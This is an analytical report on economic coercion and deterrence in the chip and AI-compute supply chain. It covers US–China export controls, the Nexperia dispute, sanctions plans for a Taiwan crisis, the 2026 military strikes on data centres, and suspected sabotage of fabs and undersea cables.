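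The larger clash began that autumn, on 30 September, when the United States published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its control list and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese material. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these China's strictest controls yet because they covered products with even trace Chinese content. She also warned of the danger to chip supply. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. Three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest measures for a year.

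When the year ended in November 2026, both sides kept their measures suspended but did not repeal them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had extended its suspension of the rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the same end date for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, though Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on dual-use exports to the American military stayed in place.

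Both governments also imposed new controls during the truce. In June 2026 the United States added companies to its list of firms it links to the Chinese military, and China responded with export controls on ten American entities. The same month, China added whistleblower channels, reporting rules and penalties to its mineral controls, according to *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system* (Gao, 2026). These changes should make smuggling harder and a future cut-off more effective.

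The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Chinese companies rent much of their compute abroad, so the rule could hurt them badly.

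Main controls, as of early December 2026:

| Measure | First imposed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
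| American licences for remote access to AI chips | November 2026 | In force |

### Did the threats work, or did both sides buy time?

The case for deterrence rests on what happened to the US Affiliates Rule and China's October rare earth controls. Each would have disrupted thousands of companies. Each government suspended its measure when the other did, and both suspensions expire on the same day. Washington had shown little sign of wanting to withdraw the Affiliates Rule before China announced its controls, so the threat of losing rare earths probably changed its mind.

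China's threat did not stop the remote-access rule, however. On 17 November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Washington put the rule into force two days later, and on 24 November China extended the gallium suspension anyway. Beijing may have been bluffing, or it may not have wanted to use its strongest weapon on this rule with another summit due in December. Either way, American officials have learned that they can impose a substantial new control without immediately losing gallium supplies.

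The U.S. chip export rule has given Chinese officials reason to doubt American assurances. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That gives Beijing less reason to keep exporting the metals, and it may already be holding some back. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, who says China has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once.

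There is also good evidence that both sides are using the truce to make themselves less vulnerable to each other's threats. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The process will be slow. The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026) reports that more than 28,000 parts in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain four minerals whose supply China dominates. China, meanwhile, has been moving its AI companies to Huawei's chips.

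China's choice of targets in June 2026 suggests that it sees American rare-earth producers as a danger to its leverage and wants to slow them down. The ten American entities it targeted included two such producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market judges in *China Hits Back* that the controls matter little for magnet exports but could raise costs and cause delays for American rare-earth projects.

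The truce probably contains a lot of both restraint and delay. The threats seem to have deterred each side from its most disruptive measures but left room for narrower ones. Politics helped too, since Trump wanted farm sales and a friendly summit, and Xi wanted to keep the relationship stable. A better test will come when substitutes for Chinese rare earths arrive. MP Materials plans to open a much larger magnet factory in 2028. If Washington becomes noticeably bolder after that, fear of losing Chinese rare earths was probably much of the reason for its earlier restraint.

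### Nexperia

A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how quickly retaliation can hurt a smaller country and its trading partners. Nexperia, which is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes transistors and diodes that sell for a few cents each and go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him soon afterwards. Wingtech was already on an American blacklist, so the Affiliates Rule would also have restricted Nexperia.

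On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers had small stocks and needed months to approve other parts. Honda stopped its factory in Celaya, Mexico, and cut production in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. China began exempting chips for civilian use after the Trump–Xi truce, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

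China's ban thus helped reverse the Dutch government's decision in less than seven weeks. The prospect of retaliation had not deterred that decision, probably because Dutch officials did not expect such a strong response. Other European governments now have a clear example to consider before they act against a Chinese-owned chip company. Yet the minister responsible, Vincent Karremans, later said he would do the same again, and the court did not reinstate the chief executive.

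The reversal did not restore the supply chain either. Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan in October, and the plant there looked for wafers within China. Honda had to pause production again around the new year, this time in Japan and China. Even after a government lifts an export ban, which it can do in a day, companies that have stopped trusting each other may take much longer to resume business.

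### Sanctions prepared for an attack on Taiwan

These disputes were over tariffs, licences and the control of one company. An attack on Taiwan would be worth far more to China, so the threatened punishment would have to be much larger to deter it.

Cutting off advanced chips would add little to the threat of retaliation, because the formula already includes the loss of Taiwan's chips as harm China would do to itself. If 20 of the 60 units of threatened retaliation came from withholding Taiwanese chips, removing this double count would lower the expected punishment by 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 and raise the value of attacking from 13 to 22. Plans for a Taiwan crisis therefore concentrate on banks, trade and investment.

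*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (2023), by Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz for the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, examines what the G7 group of rich democracies might do in a crisis short of war. Sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk, about as much as Britain's annual output. Sanctions on the aerospace industry alone would directly affect only $2.2 billion of G7 exports, but Chinese retaliation could threaten another $33 billion. The bank sanctions would frighten China but also do enormous damage to the countries imposing them, while the aerospace sanctions would hardly frighten it. Vest and Kratz conclude that economic threats could support military deterrence but could not replace it.

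The STAND with Taiwan Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, would require the president to impose broad financial and trade sanctions if China invaded Taiwan. A president could not then simply decide that sanctions were too expensive. But the law would bind only the United States, and Congress could repeal it or grant exceptions once the costs became clear.

Hugo Bromley and Eyck Freymann doubt that anyone would carry out an overnight break with China. In *On Day One*, a plan published by the Hoover Institution, they propose "avalanche decoupling" instead. The United States and its partners would raise tariffs on Chinese goods in steps, slowly at first and then faster, so that companies have time to move. Countries that joined would coordinate through a new economic board. China would suffer less in the first month than under sudden sanctions, but it would have more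 reason to believe the threat. However, a leader who expects to conquer Taiwan within weeks may not care much about tariffs that start to hurt a year later.

### Would allies join in?

All of these plans depend on other governments, and each government would be tempted to let the others pay. Economists at Germany's Kiel Institute and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that a sudden end to trade with China would cut German output by about 5% at first. If a package needs six governments and each independently has an 85% chance of joining, the chance that all six join is only 38%. In practice, they would watch each other, so the more likely results are that nearly all of them join or that the coalition never forms.

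China is already trying to influence the decision. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could allow its forces to fight. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) attributes a further tightening of China's mineral controls partly to anger at this remark, and reports a 150-fold price gap for yttrium oxide. The one-year truce never covered yttrium, which was on the April 2025 list. In June 2026 Chinese officials were still demanding that Japan correct its mistakes, so the pressure had apparently not made Takaichi back down. It may still have led other leaders to say less about Taiwan.

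The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives some grounds for optimism. Within days, the G7 froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, a step few had expected. But Europe kept buying Russian gas for years, and India and China bought the oil that Europe refused. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's, and far more companies depend on it, so sanctions on China would probably have wider exceptions.

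### Do threats wear out?

Each use of economic pressure helps the target learn to live without the restricted supply, and, as in Park's model, the target may not return to the supplier afterwards. China's mineral controls have already prompted Western governments to fund mines and magnet factories. Using economic pressure in peacetime also shows how much economic harm a government will tolerate. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China to 145% and cut them about five weeks later. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Americans would tire of much costlier sanctions over Taiwan.

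But a threat that has never been carried out is hard to believe. Before 2025, many Western officials doubted that China would withhold rare earths from carmakers, and few doubt it now. Using controls also builds the institutions that Farrell and Newman considered necessary. American officials learned from their failure with Huawei in 2019 how to write a rule that worked in 2020. The best compromise may be to use controls sparingly in peacetime and keep the most damaging measures, such as sanctions on large banks, for an actual attack.

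Those measures would still have to outweigh what China hoped to gain, so economic threats are better suited to deterring limited attacks. If China held up Taiwanese chip shipments for two weeks to win a small concession, a tariff that rose with each further week of delay could soon cost it more than the concession was worth. China could also stop the increases by letting the ships and aircraft through, but it would have to believe that the tariffs would then be lifted.

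## What did the 2026 strikes on data centres show?

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked privately owned data centres. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian sites in September, and Ukraine hit Russian sites in October. Most of the buildings ran ordinary online services such as banking and email, though some also trained AI models. The attacks give some direct evidence of what effect threats and retaliation can have once a government is willing to strike this part of the supply chain.

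### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

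The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payment services in the Gulf for more than a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that they damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

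Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to find out how the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* points out that American rules normally keep government and military data in the United States or on its bases. Iran therefore had little reason to expect much military damage. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and inflict losses on America's Gulf allies and technology companies. On this reading, Iran was trying to restore deterrence by showing that a war against it would hurt everyone who supported it.

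Iran seems to have given no specific warning about data centres before 1 March. An Iranian news agency listed the property of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among "legitimate targets" only after the strikes, so the first strikes don't show that anyone ignored an Iranian threat. Fear of American retaliation did not restrain Iran, which is unsurprising because the United States was already bombing it. Iran's position was much like that of the weak state in the earlier invented example, which found an open attack worthwhile once war had reduced the additional punishment to 10 units.

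On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. If this was a reply to the Amazon strikes, it did not stop Iran. According to Georgia Tech, Iranian state media carried a statement on 31 March threatening about a dozen American technology companies, a drone strike reportedly hit Amazon in Bahrain the next day, and Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

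### The threat to Stargate

On 3 April, Iran made a threat much closer to textbook deterrence. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a Revolutionary Guards general, released a video showing satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), Iran would strike it if the United States carried out Donald Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The threat also included some assurance, because it implied that Iran would spare Stargate if the United States spared the plants.

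American officials had good reason to believe the threat. Iran had hit similar buildings a month earlier, and the video included a map of a site whose location was not public. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

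A ceasefire began within a week. On 22 May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reported that an American attack on Iran's power production, followed by Iranian strikes on Gulf energy sites, had still not happened. The threat to Stargate may have contributed to that restraint, but probably only a little. Iranian attacks on the Gulf's own power plants would have hurt far more people than the loss of an unfinished data centre, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had already raised oil prices. Trump may also never have intended to carry out his threat.

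Iran then made broader threats. In mid-October its security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. On 23 October, Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026) reported a threat to oil facilities, cables, data centres and AI sites in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel attacked again. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated the threat on 30 November. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN, as quoted in Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, he was threatening sites still under construction.

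Rezaei's prediction of the "greatest economic crisis of the century" is hard to believe, because most of the computing power of American AI companies is in the United States, and Stargate UAE was due to open only its first 200 megawatts in 2026. The American stock market might still lose more value than the buildings were worth, since technology companies account for so much of its growth. The threat could work even if Rezaei is exaggerating, because it only needs to make renewed bombing look slightly worse to a president who is already undecided.

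Much of the loss would fall on the Gulf states. Soliman explains that they often provide the capital for these projects, which reduces the risk to American companies. That weakens Iran's threat against Washington but gives Gulf governments a strong reason to ask Washington not to resume the war. Iran also has some reason to leave the sites alone in the meantime, because it can't threaten a data centre it has already destroyed.

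### Did the Emirates change course?

In May, Soliman argued that Iran had failed to frighten the Gulf states out of AI. They still had plenty of money, cheap energy and a good location for serving users in South Asia and East Africa. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. Soliman relied partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who had an incentive to sound confident, but the continued investment supports their account.

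By September, however, the Emirates were changing their building plans. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, based on six unnamed sources, described changes to the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate. It was originally planned as a single site of 26 square kilometres. The new plan would probably spread most of the data centres across the country, add air defences and put some buildings underground. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. They had begun their review soon after Iran's first attacks.

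The first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, was expected to continue with some added protection, possibly including more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, said work was going as planned but the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the later phases.

Iran therefore seems to have changed the project without stopping it. If it wanted to drive American AI companies out of the Emirates, it has mostly failed so far, but it has probably made their presence there somewhat more expensive.

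The redesign also weakens Iran's future threats. If the remaining four gigawatts were split equally among eight sites, the Emirates would lose one gigawatt in an attack that stopped two of them, whereas they could have lost all four in an attack that stopped the original campus. Economic pressure similarly weakens as its targets adapt.

### Russia and Ukraine exchange strikes

Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications began in mid-September. According to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted the campaign as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks. A strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services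 across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that Russia had damaged at least six data centres by the end of the month.

The effects varied greatly with how well the owner had prepared. On 25 September Russia damaged a data centre owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day a strike shut down a data centre owned by another company, Cosmonova, and interrupted several television channels.

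Russia may well have wanted its strikes on Ukrainian data centres to have both military and civilian effects. Its Defence Ministry said it was hitting them because they processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. A day later, the ministry showed a drone labelled "Digital detox" on social media and said the detox was mandatory, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The joke suggests that the ministry also welcomed cutting off civilians' internet access. The founder of MiroHost, a hosting company whose data centre Russia destroyed, thought the aim was to disrupt businesses and spread panic. Ukraine's foreign minister said Moscow wanted to block air-raid alerts.

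Ukraine does not seem to have publicly threatened Russian data centres before it attacked them. *Удары РФ по дата-центрам в Украине* (Ханас, 2026) reports that on 25 September President Volodymyr Zelensky promised better protection for Ukraine's own data centres. But Russia could have guessed that Ukraine might respond in kind, because Ukraine had already answered attacks on its power grid by bombing Russian oil refineries.

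On 8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo owned by Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and forced the site to shut down. A day later they hit Yandex's site in Kaluga. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that Fire Point, which made the drones, said they had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre. On 11 October a third attack completely shut down the Yandex site in Vladimir. Ukraine then struck a data centre and AI hub in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October, and a site in St Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

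Zelensky said of the first Yandex strike, "We always respond in kind." He also announced that more responses would follow, as 24 Канал's *Украина не отвечает детям* (2026) reported.

### How long did the damage last?

Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Customers had trouble with email, taxis, food deliveries and payments, and some Russian courts postponed hearings. On 22 October, ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reported that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years.

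Services recovered faster than that. By 11 November most were working again, although full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. The facilities hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity.

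Russia had little spare capacity to replace the data centres that Ukraine struck. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026), nearly 90% of Russia's available cloud resources were occupied, and companies began looking for data centres abroad. Russian policy makes that difficult because it requires companies to store their data in Russia. Ukraine had already placed critical data on servers in allied European countries, so it had less to lose if both sides struck each other's data centres.

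The lasting effect on Russian AI is harder to judge. The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. By mid-October, Yandex had not said whether the attacks damaged the supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, said the strikes had set the country far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects further harm to Russian AI but almost no effect on the global race, since Russia was already years behind the United States and China. If the supercomputers survived, the harm to Russia may be temporary.

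### Did Ukraine's retaliation deter Russia?

Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres continued after the Yandex strikes. Sputnik's *俄军10月打击5个乌克兰数据中心* (2026) reported that on 16 October Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Vladimir Putin that Russian forces were hitting data centres, bridges and railways under a General Staff plan. Three days later, a ballistic missile damaged a Datagroup data centre beyond repair, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Datagroup again served its customers from backup sites.

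The attacks continued into the winter, according to two Russian outlets. On 22 November, AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026) reported that Russian drones had hit the server rooms of another company, MKM Telecom. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported that in the early hours of 2 December Russia struck a data centre in Dnipro, which Russia's Defence Ministry accused of processing intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine's forces.

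It is unclear whether the attacks became more or less frequent. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five sites in the ministry's October reports. But it left out four others that the ministry said on 6 October it had hit, as reported in Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). Including them brings the total to nine. One of the four, Parkovy, also appears in Antoniuk's list of sites damaged in September, so the ministry may have announced some strikes late. With records this poor, a rise or fall of a third from one month to the next could easily go unnoticed.

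The Yandex strikes and Zelensky's warning of more to come did not make Russia stop. This is the best example of failed deterrence in either war. Russia had no reason to doubt that Ukraine could and would carry out its threat, because Ukraine had just carried out such strikes and did so four more times in the next ten days.

Poor assurance may explain why such a believable threat failed. Suppose, for illustration, that continuing the strikes is worth 15 to Russia and that further Ukrainian attacks on its data centres would mean a loss of 50. Suppose also that Russian leaders see a 90% chance of those attacks if they continue and a 70% chance even if they stop. Continuing then adds only 0.2 × 50 = 10 to their expected losses, less than the 15 they gain, so they continue. If they thought stopping would cut the chance to 20%, continuing would add 35, and they would do better to stop.

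Russia had good reason for the more pessimistic estimate. Ukraine was trying to damage the Russian economy in any way it could, and data centres had proved easy to disable. Even a promise to spare them would have been hard to believe. The two governments also struggled to agree on limits for other targets. On 11 October Trump announced that they had accepted an "energy ceasefire" but gave no details, and Kyiv reported Russian attacks on energy sites afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026).

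Russia might have attacked more often if Ukraine had not retaliated, and the retaliation could still make other governments more reluctant to attack the data centres of a country that can hit back. But those governments could also learn from the same events that a few drones can disrupt a large country's online services for weeks. After the strikes on Amazon, RUSI warned that others would probably follow Iran's example, and Russia began its own campaign six months later. There is no evidence that Russia was copying Iran, but the strikes on Amazon evidently did not create a taboo against such attacks.

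Ukraine may not have cared much whether the strikes deterred Russia. They harmed an enemy's economy, which would have been reason enough to carry them out. Zelensky called them a response in kind, which made them easier to justify to allies, whatever he expected Russia to do next.

### Did the attackers choose easy targets?

The attackers may have chosen data centres mainly because they were easy to hit. Georgia Tech suggests this about Iran's strikes, noting that commercial data centres are large and fragile and lack their own air defences. ABC News calls them softer targets than oil refineries because a drone carrying fairly little explosive can do lasting damage.

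The small share of Iranian weapons that hit data centres gives this view some support. According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 403 of them got past the Gulf's defences. The strikes and claimed strikes that Georgia Tech describes amount to four or five hits on data centres, or about 1% of the weapons that got through. A government determined to destroy American AI in the Gulf would probably have aimed at data centres more often.

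RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two data centres in the Emirates, because its other strikes were fairly precise and its drones could easily hit such large buildings. Ukraine's choices look even more deliberate. The three Yandex sites included the company's largest data centre and housed all three of its supercomputers. If Ukraine had picked three of Yandex's six data centres at random, it would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of choosing those three. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence for deliberate targeting, because it was made after the results were known and Ukraine might have considered another combination just as valuable.

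The data centres were probably attacked both because they were easy to hit and because they were valuable. Which reason mattered more affects what would prevent another attack. An attacker that mainly wants an easy target may go elsewhere if the owner adds air defences or moves the servers underground. One that badly wants to destroy a particular supercomputer will accept more failed attempts, so protection has to be much better.

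Iran's treatment of Stargate does not settle the question. Iran threatened the site and targeted the nearby air base, but there is no report that it attacked Stargate itself. Iran may have expected strong defences there, seen little point in hitting an unfinished building, or preferred to keep the threat of an attack as leverage. The ceasefire also left it only a few days to act.

### What can these wars reveal about the United States and China?

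All these attacks took place in wars that were already under way. Iran and Ukraine were under bombardment when they struck, and Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than four years, so none of them risked starting a war by hitting a data centre. If China openly attacked an American data centre in peacetime, or the United States attacked a Chinese one, retaliation could lead to a war between nuclear powers. Threats of retaliation could therefore be an effective deterrent in peacetime, even though they failed in Ukraine.

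The attackers in 2026 also had very little to lose economically from the damage itself. Iran did not depend on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and Russia and Ukraine had hardly any trade left to protect. China, by contrast, would lose a great deal if Taiwan's fabs stopped. The 2026 strikes therefore provide almost no evidence about whether economic entanglement restrains an attacker.

Attribution was also unusually easy. Ukraine and Russia announced their attacks, and the Revolutionary Guards explained theirs to state media. The 2026 cases therefore can't show how governments would behave if they thought they could avoid blame.

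We can learn more from the wars about what might happen to data centres once the United States and China were already fighting. Russia and Ukraine put civilian data centres on their target lists even though each could hit the other's. American and Chinese leaders would have a stronger reason for restraint, because strikes on each other's homelands could lead to nuclear war. That reason applies less to data centres in other countries, such as the sites American companies own in the Gulf and those where Chinese companies rent computing power in South-East Asia. Either side could attack these sites without bombing the other's territory, much as Iran hurt an American company by bombing the Emirates.

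## Can covert sabotage be deterred?

Unlike the states that struck data centres in 2026, a saboteur tries to avoid being identified. In the invented example, an open attack with a 0.9 chance of attribution was worth 13 to the attacker. If hiding cuts that chance to 0.3, the expected punishment falls from 27 to 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9, and the value of attacking rises to 31.

Threatening more punishment does little to offset this. Even if the victim were certain to retaliate whenever it identified the attacker, the attack would still be worth 22 units to the attacker. If the chance of retaliation stayed at 50%, the punishment would have to exceed about 267 units to deter the attack, compared with about 89 for an open attack.

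These figures overstate the advantage of secrecy, because they assume that a hidden attack can achieve as much as an open one. A saboteur usually has to do less damage if it is to pass for an accident. If success were worth only 70 instead of 100, the value of attacking would fall back to 13. Secrecy also makes blackmail difficult, since a government can't easily offer to stop attacks it denies carrying out. Entanglement, at least, discourages hidden attacks as much as open ones.

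### Why the victim may not punish anyone

Investigators may never learn who carried out an act of covert sabotage, or even that it was sabotage. In August 2018 a computer virus stopped machines in several of TSMC's fabs for up to three days. In January 2019 a bad batch of chemicals ruined thousands of wafers and cut the company's sales that quarter by about $550 million. TSMC blamed the virus on a mistake during the installation of new equipment, and the ruined wafers on a supplier. There is no good reason to doubt either explanation. But a saboteur would want the same results, and investigators who had seen many accidents would reasonably start by looking for another one.

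A government that finds the culprit may be unable to prove it in public without revealing how it knows. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, many security researchers found the published evidence unconvincing. The New York Times later reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain why the FBI was confident but reluctant to share its evidence. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to offer proof that the public will believe.

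The damage from each act may also be too small to justify a serious response. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) describes "gray-zone" attackers who stay just below the red line, leave quickly and deny bad intent. No government would sanction China's largest banks over one broken cable to a small island.

### Spies and saboteurs

Most of the known hacking of Taiwan's chip industry looks like espionage. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes three Chinese state-sponsored groups that targeted the industry between March and June 2025, including firms that make, design and test chips, their suppliers, and investment analysts. Proofpoint thought the motive was most likely espionage, and the choice of targets supports this, since sabotaging an investment analyst would achieve very little. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, also concluded that attacks on the science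 parks where chip firms cluster aimed to steal technology, according to TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025*. Hackers who want to steal technology have some reason to keep a fab running, because a fab that has stopped produces nothing new to steal.

The bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against Taiwan's critical infrastructure in 2025, up 6% from 2024 (Taipei Times, 2026). That total is a poor measure of danger, because most of the attempts were probably automated and failed. The change in targets is more worrying. Attacks on the energy sector rose about tenfold, and the hackers took an interest in the systems that control energy companies' equipment. Access to those systems would be more useful for causing a blackout than for stealing trade secrets, and fabs can't run without power. A spokesman for China's Taiwan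 Affairs Office called the bureau's findings fabricated and accused Taiwan of hacking the mainland, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*.

The best public evidence that China is preparing for sabotage comes from the United States. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that American officials raised the alarm in May 2023 about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign to penetrate American infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies added that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases at least five years earlier, and that these targets did not fit ordinary espionage. Data centres need power, water and communications, so sabotage aimed at American cities could interrupt AI computing too. But nobody has publicly shown that the hackers used this access to shut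 anything down.

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of America's National Security Agency, regards these intrusions as deliberate preparation for a future conflict, according to Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*. China officially denies them, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting and linked it to American support for Taiwan. If that is right, China wanted Washington to know what it could do and was using its hidden access as a deterrent.

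There seems to be no publicly proven case of a state covertly sabotaging an advanced chip factory. This is weaker evidence of restraint than an absence of missile strikes would be, because the most successful sabotage might still be mistaken for an accident.

### Damaged cables

Suspected sabotage around Taiwan is better documented publicly at sea. In February 2023, both main undersea cables failed to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. Residents struggled to book medical appointments, and some bought Chinese SIM cards to get a signal. Taiwanese authorities linked the failures to Chinese vessels, but *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) notes that public evidence did not establish that Beijing had ordered the damage.

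Prosecutors in Taiwan, Finland and Hong Kong have since pursued several ships' crews, with mixed results:

| Ship | Damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Tai 58 | Cable near Taiwan, February 2025 | Taiwanese court jailed the captain for three years |
| Hai Hong Gong 66 | Cable off Dongyin, in the Matsu islands, March 2026 | Taiwanese prosecutors brought no charges |
| Newnew Polar Bear | Gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, October 2023 | Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charges |
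| Eagle S | Cables in the Gulf of Finland, December 2024 | Finnish court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court revived it |
| Fitburg | Two cables in the Gulf of Finland, December 2025 | Finnish court jailed the captain and the boatswain |

The convictions establish that the crews were guilty, but not that a government sent them. Yet the USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, states as fact that China has sabotaged cables near Taiwan and in the Baltic Sea. The commission may be right, because intelligence agencies sometimes know things that courts don't.

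Damage to a subsea cable could easily be accidental, since fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults that occur around the world each year. Suppose one fault in 20 is deliberate, and a ship that damages a cable is ten times as likely to have crossed it several times if the damage was deliberate. If investigators find that the ship did cross several times, the chance of sabotage is still only about 34%. That would justify watching the ship closely, but it is far below what a court needs to convict. In the Dongyin case, Taiwanese prosecutors did not charge the captain, citing insufficient evidence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026).

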